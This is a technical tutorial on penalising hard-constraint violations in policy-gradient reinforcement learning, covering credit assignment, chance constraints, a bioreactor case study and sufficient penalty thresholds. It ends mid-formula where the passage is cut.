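# Penalties for hard constraints in policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and the credit-assignment problem they create

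## Policy gradients, hard constraints and the penalised return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Researchers use reinforcement learning to control robots, heat buildings, schedule bridge repairs and train language models. Policy-gradient methods, a large family within the field, adjust the agent's behaviour directly by raising or lowering the probability of each action according to the rewards that follow.

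Many tasks have a hard constraint, a rule that the agent must never break. For example, a repair plan must stay within budget, and a drone must stay inside its altitude corridor. A common way to teach such a rule is to subtract a large penalty from the agent's score whenever the agent breaks it. This takes about one line of code, but it may not work, because the learning algorithm has to use a single low score at the end of an attempt to adjust the individual decisions that led to it.

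### States, episodes and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state, which ideally contains all the information it needs to choose well, and selects an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the sum of its rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates these terms with a rabbit on a grid of four cells. Reaching the carrot gives a reward of 10 and entering a hazardous cell gives −100, so a rabbit that reaches the carrot and then enters the hazard has a total of −90. Credit assignment is easy here because the penalty arrives on the same step as the action that caused it.

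Many set-ups also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while with γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Any value below 1 weakens late penalties. With γ = 0.9, for example, a penalty of 100 that falls seven steps after the action at fault adds only about 48 to the penalty counted in that action's return.

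The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In policy-gradient methods, it is a probability distribution π(a | s) over actions a given the state s, with adjustable parameters θ that are usually the weights of a neural network. The agent needs this randomness to try different actions in the same state and learn what reward each one brings.

A toy task, the ten-step example, is small enough to work through by hand. At each of ten steps the agent picks left or right. Every "right" pays 1 and every "left" pays nothing, without discounting. The state is simply the number of the step. Each step has its own parameter, a logit θₜ, which the logistic function converts into the probability of choosing right:

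pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₜ))

All ten logits start at 0, so every probability starts at 0.5. The episode violates the constraint if and only if the agent chooses right at step 3, and the agent learns whether a violation occurred only at the end. An agent that ignores the constraint can earn at most 10, while one that satisfies it can earn at most 9, by choosing right at every step except step 3. An untrained agent earns 5 on average and violates the constraint in half of its episodes.

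This example is simpler than any real task, but we know in advance that step 3 causes the penalty, so it is easy to check whether a learning rule attributes the penalty to that step or to something else.

### From sampled episodes to a better policy

The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the expected return fastest. Given this gradient, an agent could improve its policy by repeatedly taking a small step in that direction and recomputing the gradient. But the agent generally can't calculate the gradient directly, because the return also depends on the environment, whose workings are unknown.

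A short derivation avoids this problem. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) presents it for minimising costs, and the same steps work for maximising rewards. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each resulting state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so they vanish on differentiation, leaving only the policy's terms, which the agent can compute exactly. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p then makes the gradient an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by playing some.

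The simplest estimator of this kind is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. After each episode it changes the parameters by

Δθ = α · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α is the step size, a small positive number that sets how far one episode can move the policy, and R is the observed return. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step t more likely, and the sum runs over all the steps of the episode. The update therefore makes every action in the episode more likely in proportion to the return, or less likely if the return was negative. Williams proved that with a common step size these updates, averaged over episodes, equal α times the gradient of the expected return.

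In the ten-step example, let aₜ be 1 for right and 0 for left. The derivative of log π with respect to θₜ is then aₜ − pₜ, which at the start is +0.5 after a "right" and −0.5 after a "left". Suppose the first episode contains six rights, none of them at step 3, and α is 0.1. At each step where the policy went right, the logit rises by 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which raises the probability of going right to about 0.57. At each step where it went left, the logit falls by the same amount, and the probability of going right drops to about 0.43. REINFORCE has therefore made all four lefts more likely, although three of them gave up a reward for no benefit.

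This is a real error in any single episode, but it averages out over many. Leaving the constraint aside, episodes with a "right" at a given step earn on average one point more than episodes with a "left" there, so the pushes towards "right" are larger on average. The number of episodes needed depends on the noise, which most refinements of REINFORCE are designed to reduce.

The simplest refinement is to subtract a reference value b, called a baseline, from the return, so that R − b replaces R. If b is roughly the average return, better-than-average episodes reinforce their actions and worse-than-average ones discourage them. The expected gradient stays the same, provided b does not depend on the action. Bloor and colleagues show that this is because the action probabilities in a state always sum to one, so updates weighted by a constant raise some probabilities, lower others and cancel on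 average. In the ten-step example, again without the constraint, the estimated gradient for each logit has a mean of 0.25 at the start whatever the baseline, but its variance falls from about 6.8 with no baseline to about 0.56 with b = 5. Williams had no theory for choosing the baseline, but reported that in experiments an adaptive one could greatly speed up learning.

Reward-to-go removes another source of noise. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so the update for step t can use only the rewards from step t onward. In the example, this cuts the variance for step 10 to about 0.06 even without a baseline, because the first nine rewards drop out. It doesn't change the update for step 1, which has no earlier rewards to drop.

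A baseline can also vary with the state. A critic is a learned estimate, v(s), of the expected return from state s onward, and the advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in that state. In the unconstrained example, the advantage at the start is +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left" at every step. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a critic together. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two ways for the critic to score an action. It can use the advantage itself or the temporal-difference error, r + γv(s′) − v(s), which compares the estimate before a step with the reward plus the estimate after it. The temporal-difference error doesn't require a complete episode, but it passes the critic's mistakes on to the policy.

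Most practical work uses one of two descendants of REINFORCE. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) reuses each batch of episodes for several updates, whereas REINFORCE discards it after one, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes PPO's objective as a heuristic against excessively large changes to the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), often used to train language models, has no critic and scores each sampled answer against the mean and standard deviation of a group of answers to the same question.

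### Never, rarely, or low on average

Saying that an agent "must respect a constraint" can mean quite different things, and a method that achieves one of them may be useless for another.

A hard constraint allows no violation in any episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines one version, in which the total cost of an episode must stay within a limit with probability 1. Other versions apply at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the maximum dose in radiation therapy and the torque limit of a robot arm, since exceeding the torque limit even once can do irreversible damage.

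A chance constraint allows violations but caps their frequency:

Pr(total cost > d) ≤ δ

where d is the limit for one episode and δ the tolerated share of episodes above it. A mission planner who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash on landing has a chance constraint.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) asks only that the expected cost stay under a threshold:

E[total cost] ≤ d

This suits budgets, where a dear month and a cheap month really do offset each other. It does not suit collisions.

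A policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 50 in the remaining one has an average cost of 0.5, so it satisfies a CMDP constraint with a threshold of 1. It also satisfies a chance constraint that tolerates costs above 1 in 5% of episodes, but violates one that tolerates them in only 0.1%. It violates the hard constraint too. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, note that a limit on expected cost may fail to control rare episodes with a very high cost, and they call the chance constraint the stronger requirement. It is stronger for reliability, but satisfying it does not guarantee that the limit on expected cost is also satisfied. If the one bad episode had a cost of 5,000 instead of 50, the policy would still satisfy the 5% chance constraint, but its average cost would rise to 50.

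Much of the literature starts from expected cost, mostly because the mathematics is easier. Expected cost is linear in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, so a small problem with known dynamics becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. A chance constraint depends on the distribution of whole episodes, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally nonconvex. Bloor and colleagues, writing for chemical engineers, remark in a footnote that satisfying constraints in expectation is typically insufficient for most engineering systems. This matters for hard constraints because "constraint satisfaction" in a paper may refer only to satisfaction in expectation.

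The CMDP and the chance constraint are the same condition if the cost is 1 when an episode fails and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost is then the probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues note that discounting makes this equivalence only approximate, and the gap can be large. At γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps counts as about 0.37 of a failure. Wachi and colleagues use an inequality that helps when unsafe steps are easier to count than unsafe episodes. The probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode is at most the expected number of steps spent in one, so holding that number below 0.01 keeps at least 99% of episodes free of unsafe states. The bound is conservative because an episode with twenty unsafe steps counts twenty times.

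In the ten-step example, whether the policy satisfies a constraint depends only on p₃, the probability of "right" at step 3. The hard constraint requires p₃ = 0. A chance constraint requires p₃ ≤ δ, and a CMDP with a cost of 1 per violating episode requires the same with its threshold in place of δ. The logistic function never outputs exactly 0, so the policy can approach the hard constraint but never satisfy it exactly while the agent samples its actions.

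"Hard" also has a different meaning in the theory of learning CMDPs online, where "hard violation" measures constraint violation during training. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) explains that hard violation adds up only the amounts by which the learner exceeds the constraint, whereas "soft violation" lets episodes within the limit offset those that exceed it. The constraint itself can still be on expected cost, even when an algorithm's hard violation is small.

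Control engineers use "hard constraint" in yet another sense. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) studies the heating and cooling of buildings, where every room should stay within a comfortable temperature range. One of the paper's controllers uses a model to predict the result of each possible action and considers only those predicted to keep the rooms in range, which is a hard constraint on the prediction. When no action qualifies, the controller has to relax the constraint, and the tests still showed a small loss of comfort.

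### The penalised return

The method in question leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the number that goes into it. In place of the return R, the agent receives

R − M · V

where V is 1 if the episode violates the constraint and 0 if it does not, and M is the penalty size. With M = 100 in the ten-step example, ten rights in a row score 10 − 100 = −90. The same episode with a "left" at step 3 scores 9.

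Because V is either 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a violation. An agent that maximises the penalised return is therefore maximising its expected return minus M times that probability. M sets how much expected return the agent will give up to make a violation less likely, but the formula doesn't rule violations out. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret Lagrange multipliers in the same way, though the algorithm adjusts those during training, while M stays fixed.

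Penalties are attractive because they have few requirements. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO can all use them unchanged, since each method needs only a number at the end of the episode. Penalties also require no model of the environment, because the environment's terms vanish from the gradient, as derived above. The building controller, by contrast, has to predict how an action will affect a room's temperature before it can rule the action out. V does not have to be smooth either. It can be a yes-or-no check on the finished episode, such as a simulator's crash flag, a unit test or a line in an accounting system. Chen and colleagues call a fixed-weight penalty the "simplest and most general approach", but note that someone has to choose the weight and that the right value may differ from one setting to the next.

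Researchers have used this approach in infrastructure planning. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes earlier work in which Lei and colleagues built the total life-cycle budget into the reward of an agent that schedules maintenance for 200 bridges. Another team subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever spending exceeded the annual budget. According to the paper, such penalties do not guarantee feasibility, a badly tuned one leaves a policy that still overspends, and the agent spends much of its exploration on plans that exceed the budget, which slows learning.

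Chen and colleagues also trained PPO on the building task, with a penalty for violating the comfort requirement at the fixed weight used in the benchmark's scoring formula. After three million steps, PPO still had not learned to satisfy the requirement, even though this penalty was more informative than V because it came at every step and grew with the discomfort.

The designer can also choose when to apply the penalty. If a violation can be detected as it happens, the episode can stop there and the penalty can fall on that step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention a version of this for constraints that must hold at every step, in which any violation leads to a failure state that the agent cannot leave, with a heavy penalty. The ten-step example deliberately rules this out by reporting violations only after step 10, so M is included in the reward-to-go of all ten steps, including the seven after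 the mistake. Williams found REINFORCE especially slow on tasks with a single reward at the end of an episode, and attributed this to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

A late penalty also breaks the Markov property, which most of the theory assumes: that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. At step 10 the state is just the number 10, with no record of what the agent did at step 3, but the penalty depends on that earlier action. REINFORCE does not need the assumption because it works from whole episodes. A critic given only the step number, however, will from step 4 onward give the same estimate to an episode that has already failed and to one that has not.

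## How a penalty steers a policy toward feasible behaviour

The penalised return has an expected value of E[R] − M · Pr(V = 1), so its gradient splits into two terms:

∇E[R − M·V] = ∇E[R] − M · ∇Pr(V = 1)

The first term points towards more task reward and the second towards fewer violations. REINFORCE can estimate the violation gradient in the same way as the reward gradient, with V in place of R:

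∇Pr(V = 1) = E[V · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

*Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derived the corresponding policy-gradient formula for the probability that a whole episode stays safe. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) describe it as, to their knowledge, the first explicit expression of its kind, though the proof closely follows that of the ordinary policy gradient. They point out that the safety formula multiplies every action's term by the outcome of the whole episode instead of the reward-to-go, because one early violation makes the episode unsafe whatever follows.

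### The expected gradient in the ten-step example

In the ten-step example, the expected return is the sum of the ten probabilities, and the violation probability is p₃. The derivative of pₜ with respect to its own logit is pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is 0.25 at the start of training. The expected gradient of the penalised return is therefore 0.25(1 − M) for step 3, or −24.75 when M = 100. For each of the other nine steps it is 0.25, the same as without a penalty. On average, the policy moves sharply away from "right" at step 3 and gently towards it at every other step, as the designer wants.

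REINFORCE applies the same −M to all ten actions of a violating episode, but at step 7 the effects cancel on average. The agent went right at that step in half of the violating episodes and left in the other half, and the penalty pushes the logit down by 0.5M after a "right" and up by 0.5M after a "left". At step 3, the agent went right in every violating episode, so the penalty always pushes the logit down.

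In general, an action's average share of the penalty is M times the amount by which it raises the violation probability above the policy's average at that point. If the policy's average risk of leaving the altitude corridor is 2% and a particular turn raises it to 5%, the turn's average share is 0.03M.

The steps separate this cleanly only because each has its own logit. In a neural network, steps share parameters, so correcting one can change the others. The separation also holds only on average. With M = 100, a single violating episode gives step 7 a push 200 times as large as the correct value of 0.25.

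### What a batch has to contain

In practice the agent averages the update over a batch of episodes and usually subtracts the batch's mean return as a baseline. The weight on episode i is then

(Rᵢ − R̄) − M(Vᵢ − V̄)

where R̄ is the mean task return and V̄ the share of episodes that violate the constraint. The penalty matters only through Vᵢ − V̄, the difference between an episode and its batch. With M = 100 and 64 episodes, the penalty part of the weight works out as follows.

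| Violations in the batch | Each violating episode | Each feasible episode |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | none in the batch |
| 32 | −50 | +50 |
| 1 | −98.4 | +1.6 |
| 0 | none in the batch | 0 |

If every episode in a batch violates the constraint, the penalty cancels, however large M is, and the agent learns only from the task reward. In the ten-step example, the policy learns to go right at the other nine steps but doesn't change at step 3, since every episode took the same action there. In other tasks, the policy can move further from feasible behaviour. For example, if every repair plan in a batch is over budget and spending more always leaves the bridges in better condition, the task reward pushes the policy towards the most expensive plans.

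Removing the baseline doesn't help when the batch contains no feasible episode to compare with. Each violating episode then produces an update that lowers the probability of all its actions, weighted by the same large factor, and this is noise. Rewarding safe episodes instead of penalising unsafe ones has a similar problem. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain note that the simplest estimator built on their formula updates the policy only after episodes in which every step was safe. The reward and penalty versions differ by a constant, so they have the same expected gradient, and a mean baseline makes them identical.

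One remedy is to begin with a policy that already satisfies the constraint some of the time. Engineers often have a controller that a network can learn to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly started its penalty-trained baselines for a simulated four-rotor drone from a policy that could already follow a flight path.

The opposite problem arises later, when training has made violations rare. At a violation rate of 1%, a batch of 64 episodes contains no violations about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one batch in 157 contains any. The penalty contributes nothing in batches without violations. If the highest-reward behaviour lies close to the limit, the task reward can move the policy back towards the limit until a violation occurs.

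Raising M does not solve this, because it makes the correction after a rare violation bigger without making the gradient estimate more reliable. For small p₃, the squared mean of the penalty's contribution at step 3, divided by its variance, is about p₃ per episode, regardless of M. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same difficulty for self-driving cars, where a vehicle as safe as a human driver would cover about 100 million miles per fatal crash. They show, under a simplifying assumption, that if a share ρ of the data is safety-critical, the ordinary gradient estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that uses only the critical data. They add that training needs near misses as well as crashes. Like the mixed batches in the table, this combination allows comparison of similar situations that ended differently.

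### Why the violation probability never reaches zero

Suppose that the agent could compute the gradient exactly, so that noise and batch size did not matter. Each update would then change the logit of step 3 by

Δθ₃ = −α(M − 1) · p₃(1 − p₃)

The factor p₃ is the problem. As "right" becomes rarer at step 3, the gradient that discourages it shrinks as well. Once p₃ is small, each update lowers it by roughly α(M − 1)p₃², which means that 1/p₃ grows by about α(M − 1) per update. After k updates,

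p₃ ≈ 1 / (α(M − 1)k)

With α = 0.1 and M = 100, 1/p₃ grows by about 9.9 per update, so p₃ is about 1 in 10,000 after 1,000 updates. It takes about 10,000 updates to reach 1 in 100,000, and p₃ never reaches zero in a finite number of updates.

This slow decline is typical of softmax policies, which generalise the logistic function to more than two actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. It also proves that no faster rate is possible for this method in general. The constant depends on the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training, so a bad starting policy can make learning very slow.

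They also found that an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random, makes the policy converge much faster, but to one that keeps every action possible. In the ten-step example with M = 100, a bonus of weight 10 would stop p₃ at about 1 in 20,000 and hold the steps that don't cause the violation at a probability of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

With sampled gradients, the step size becomes critical. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the same 1/t rate for a single repeated decision, provided the steps are small enough. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) reports that other researchers have since found a small flaw in that argument, and that repairing it probably weakens the result by logarithmic factors. Lattimore proves that the total reward lost during training grows only logarithmically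 with the number of rounds, as it would if the loss per round fell like 1/t. The theorem requires a step size no larger than roughly the square of the smallest gap between the best action and a worse one, divided by the largest such gap.

The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so applying it to a penalised return means dividing all rewards by roughly M. A step size that is safe on the 0–1 scale corresponds to an α of order 1/M on the original scale, so the product α(M − 1), which sets how fast p₃ declines, stops growing with M. Rescaling also shrinks a one-point difference between two permitted actions to about 0.01 when M = 100, and the allowed step size shrinks with the square of that difference. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so larger steps may work in practice, but it suggests that a bigger penalty speeds up the decline less than the formula for p₃ implies.

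An agent can avoid the leftover probability of a violation at deployment by always taking its most likely action instead of sampling. In the ten-step example, this brings the violation rate to zero once p₃ is below 0.5. It does not guarantee zero violations when the environment itself is random.

### Yes-or-no and graded penalties

V treats all violations alike, whereas a graded penalty grows with the size of the violation. Bloor and colleagues give a linear version, β · max(0, c − κ), where c is the measured cost, κ its limit and β the weight. A quadratic version squares the excess. Yes-or-no and graded penalties are both in common use. For example, *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has a yes-or-no cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving the permitted area and, for rising above a height threshold, a cost that grows with height.

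The advantage of a graded penalty is clearest when every episode breaks the constraint. If the ten-step example instead allows at most four rights, and the agent currently goes right with probability 0.9 at every step, only about 1 episode in 6,800 stays within the limit. A batch of 64 therefore almost always contains only violations. A yes-or-no penalty is then the same for every episode, so subtracting the mean baseline removes it, and the task reward pushes the agent to go right more often. A graded penalty that subtracts 2 points for every right beyond the fourth gives episodes with seven rights a better score than episodes with nine, so the agent learns to go left before it has seen a feasible episode.

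Near the limit, a quadratic penalty can work less well than a linear one. Suppose that exceeding the limit by g adds g points of reward and incurs a penalty of μg². The excess that maximises reward minus penalty is 1/(2μ), which is 0.05 for μ = 10 and 0.005 for μ = 100, but never 0. The quadratic penalty is almost flat just beyond the limit, so a small enough violation always adds more reward than penalty. A linear penalty with a weight above 1 removes the incentive to violate the limit in this case. *CSPO* (2026) states more generally that, for penalties on expected cost, smooth penalties such as the quadratic typically need an infinite weight to reproduce the constrained solution exactly, while some penalties with a kink at the limit can do so with a finite weight, under extra conditions.

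The average of a graded penalty depends on both how often violations happen and how large they are, so an agent may accept many small violations to avoid one large one. This trade-off is reasonable for room temperatures, but not for a hard constraint under which a small violation is as unacceptable as a large one. Adding a fixed penalty for any violation to the graded one would cover both cases, but it would require choosing a second weight.

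The weight a graded penalty needs also depends on the units of the constraint. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trained agents to explore an environment with holes to avoid. When the experimenters made each hole count for less in the constraint, they needed a larger penalty weight to get similar behaviour. Squaring the excess magnifies this effect. If a concentration has a limit of 800 and the agent exceeds it by 8, the squared excess is 64 in the original units but 0.0001 as a squared fraction of the limit, so the same weight gives a penalty 640,000 times larger in the original units.

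An agent may fail to learn the constraint even with a graded penalty. This happened with the PPO building controller of Chen and colleagues, whose reward gave the penalty a weight of 0.6 and each of the two other terms a weight of 0.2.

### A bioreactor with a penalty and a safety margin

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) combines REINFORCE with a quadratic penalty, then adds a margin to make up for the penalty's shortcomings. The simulated reactor grows a cyanobacterium that produces phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The agent sets the light intensity and nitrate inflow, and its reward is the final pigment concentration minus a small term that discourages abrupt changes to the controls. At every time step, nitrate must not exceed 800, and the pigment must not exceed 0.011 times the biomass. The starting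 concentrations and three growth parameters vary randomly between batches, so a policy that succeeds in one batch can fail in another.

The target was a chance constraint requiring at least 99% of batches to satisfy both limits throughout, with 99% confidence. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. To calculate the penalty, the team expressed each violation as a fraction of its limit, squared it and multiplied the result by a weight of 10. One formula in the paper adds this penalty to the reward instead of subtracting it, which is evidently a misprint. The baseline was the mean return of the sampled batches.

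The margins, called backoffs, tighten the limits that the agent sees during training. If a backoff is 0.05, the penalty starts when nitrate reaches 95% of its true limit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the original limits, without backoffs.
2. Simulate this policy 500 times and measure how far each constraint value spreads above its mean at each time step. This spread gives the initial backoffs.
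3. Multiply all the backoffs by a common factor, retrain from the previous policy, and simulate 500 new batches to count how many satisfy both constraints.
4. Raise the factor if too few batches pass and lower it if the margin is larger than necessary, halving the search interval each time.

The team used a lower confidence bound on the true success rate to decide whether enough batches pass. A policy must complete all 500 simulations without a violation to show 99% reliability, because the bound is about 0.991 with no violations and about 0.987 with one. The search repeats this test on one policy after another, which gives an unreliable policy several chances to pass by luck. A final check on fresh simulations would make the 99% confidence more secure.

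Without backoffs, the policy exceeded the nitrate limit in the middle of the run and the pigment limit towards the end. With backoffs, it met the target, but the final pigment concentration was about 8% lower, at 0.159 rather than 0.172.

In a follow-up by largely the same team, *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) measured how often the penalty failed when used alone. They ran 1,000 simulations of each policy in two versions of the reactor problem.

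| Version | Target | Penalty alone | Penalty with backoffs | Product lost to backoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, linear penalty | 99% | 51% | 100% | about 2% |
| Model learned from data, quadratic penalty | 95% | 24% | 97% | about 11% |

The versions differ in their model, noise, penalty weight and penalty shape, so comparing them doesn't show whether a linear or quadratic penalty works better. The penalty alone was not enough because reward pushes the policy up to the limit and the penalty stops it there. The average batch therefore barely satisfies the constraint, and random variation takes many batches over it. A similar caution applies to *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), a more recent method for chemical processes, because penalising violations in predictions that leave out disturbances does not guarantee that the real plant will stay within its limits.

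The first study also warns that too large a penalty weight makes the policy overcautious, so that it settles for feasible but poor results, while too small a weight lets it largely ignore the constraint. This observation comes from earlier work, and the study did not vary the weight. The follow-up calls its weights arbitrary and argues that the guarantee does not depend on them, since a policy has to pass the simulation test whatever penalty was used to train it. The guarantee does hold for any policy that passes, but a badly chosen weight could still prevent the search from finding one, or make the product loss larger than necessary.

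Fixed penalties remain in use in the same field. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) heavily penalises constraint violations in a polymerisation reactor, but its agent has the narrower task of tuning a recipe with three phases and 14 parameters, while conventional controllers regulate the reactor temperature.

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports a more favourable result for the fixed penalty. In its experiments, a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree B1, learned to walk forward quickly without tilting too far. A fixed penalty was the only fixed weighting that satisfied the constraints throughout learning, though this depended on choosing the weight well. The paper's own method, ROGER, adjusts the weights during training. It came close to zero violations and reached about the same speed as a robot trained with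 no penalty. The difference in speed was not statistically significant (p = 0.54), although this does not rule out a small difference.

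## What a penalty can guarantee and how large it must be

In the ten-step example, going right at step 3 earns 1 point and triggers a penalty of M, so any M above 1 makes "left" the better choice there. The policy with the highest penalised return is then the best feasible policy, which earns 9 points. Raising M from 2 to 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best.

In many larger problems too, any penalty above some finite size makes the best policy feasible without reducing its reward. This guarantee covers only the policy that maximises the penalised return. Training may stop far from that policy, and a softmax policy never quite reaches it, as the slow decline of p₃ illustrates.

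### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The agent controls a system that responds predictably to its actions. It receives a discounted reward at each step and a one-off penalty if it enters a failure state, which ends the run. Some states are not failures themselves but make failure inevitable, such as when a robot has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor. The theorem assumes that the agent starts outside these states and that, if it enters one, it fails within at most T steps.

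Under these assumptions there is a finite threshold M*. For any penalty above M*, every optimal policy avoids failure for ever and earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The proof compares staying safe with crossing the point of no return. Crossing may pay well for a while, but then the penalty arrives. The penalty is large enough if even the most tempting crossing is worth less than the least attractive safe option. In discrete time this gives

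M* = [ r_out · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

- r_out is the highest reward per step beyond the point of no return. The fraction after it adds up T + 1 such rewards, with discounting.
- r_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads out of the safe states, and r_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent in them. Their difference comes one step before the other terms, hence the division by γ.
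- V_min is the worst-case constrained value. It is the return of an agent that starts in the least favourable safe state and does as well as it can without failing.
- γ^T is the factor by which discounting shrinks the penalty before it arrives.

The formula is cautious, since it compares the best crossing anywhere with the worst safe option anywhere, even if no single state offers both.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and V_min is 0. If failure follows within 10 steps, the bracket is about 8 and γ^T is about 0.35, so the threshold is about 23. If failure can take 50 steps, the threshold is about 2,150. It rises mainly because a penalty 50 steps away is discounted to about half a percent of its size. The temptation, measured by the bracket, grows only from 8 to 11.

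With γ = 0.99, the two thresholds fall to about 13 and 68, but a higher discount factor doesn't always lower the threshold. If rewards instead lie between −1 and 0, and an agent in the worst safe state receives a reward of −1 at every step forever, the threshold for T = 10 rises from about 32 at γ = 0.9 to about 112 at γ = 0.99. It rises because failure ends the negative rewards, and a higher discount factor gives more weight to those in the distant future.

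Even the smallest penalty that works can grow steeply with delay. Massiani and colleagues exactly solve a problem in which a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off. Here the continuous-time version of the formula gives the smallest penalty that works. With the paper's shelf length, speed and discount rate, that penalty is about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time and about 295 if it lasts 5. They conclude that designers should make the agent "fail fast". If a run passes through two doomed states in turn, the penalty should come at the first.

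The required penalty also depends on the reward function. In another example, a simulated satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. Rewarding the satellite for being near the right distance, regardless of its speed, raised the required penalty to 111, because the satellite could now earn rewards in states where failure was already unavoidable. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use, even in safe states, raised it to 136. A designer can therefore reduce the necessary penalty by removing rewards that the agent can still collect once failure is unavoidable, and by avoiding unnecessary deductions before then.

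The theorem assumes that the agent can choose its action in each state independently. This assumption fails for neural networks, because their parameters affect many states at once, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case. They also expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, since very large ones can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

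### Setting the penalty from observed rewards

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, arrive at a simpler formula by charging the penalty repeatedly. An agent that violates the constraint stays in the unsafe state for ever and receives −C at every step. According to their result, an optimal policy always takes safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

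Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the largest number of steps between an irrecoverable state and the violation. The proof is one step short because it counts H from the unsafe action, but the definition counts it from the state that this action leads to. Replacing H with H + 1 corrects this.

The next table compares the corrected formula with the threshold for a one-off penalty, again for rewards between 0 and 1 and a V_min of 0.

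| Discount factor | Longest delay (steps) | One-off penalty | Recurring penalty per step | Discounted total of recurring penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22.9 | 2.19 | 21.9 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2,147 | 215 | 2,146 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 12.7 | 0.12 | 11.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 68.0 | 0.67 | 67.0 |

The totals differ by exactly 1 point because the one-off formula allows for a final reward in the failure state. A recurring penalty of 0.12 deters the agent about as much as a one-off penalty of 12.7, so penalty sizes from two projects are comparable only if both apply the penalty in the same way.

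Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that recalculates the penalty C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and learns a model of the environment to predict 10 steps ahead. On four simulated robots, it earned rewards comparable to those of several safe-learning methods that do not predict ahead, with far fewer violations. Their safety proof for learned models requires the agent to plan for the worst outcome possible under the model. The algorithm uses average predictions instead, because planning for the worst outcome hampered exploration, so the proof does not cover the version they tested.

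Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, also allow for chance. They consider undiscounted tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their "Minmax penalty" is

(r_max − r_min) · D / K

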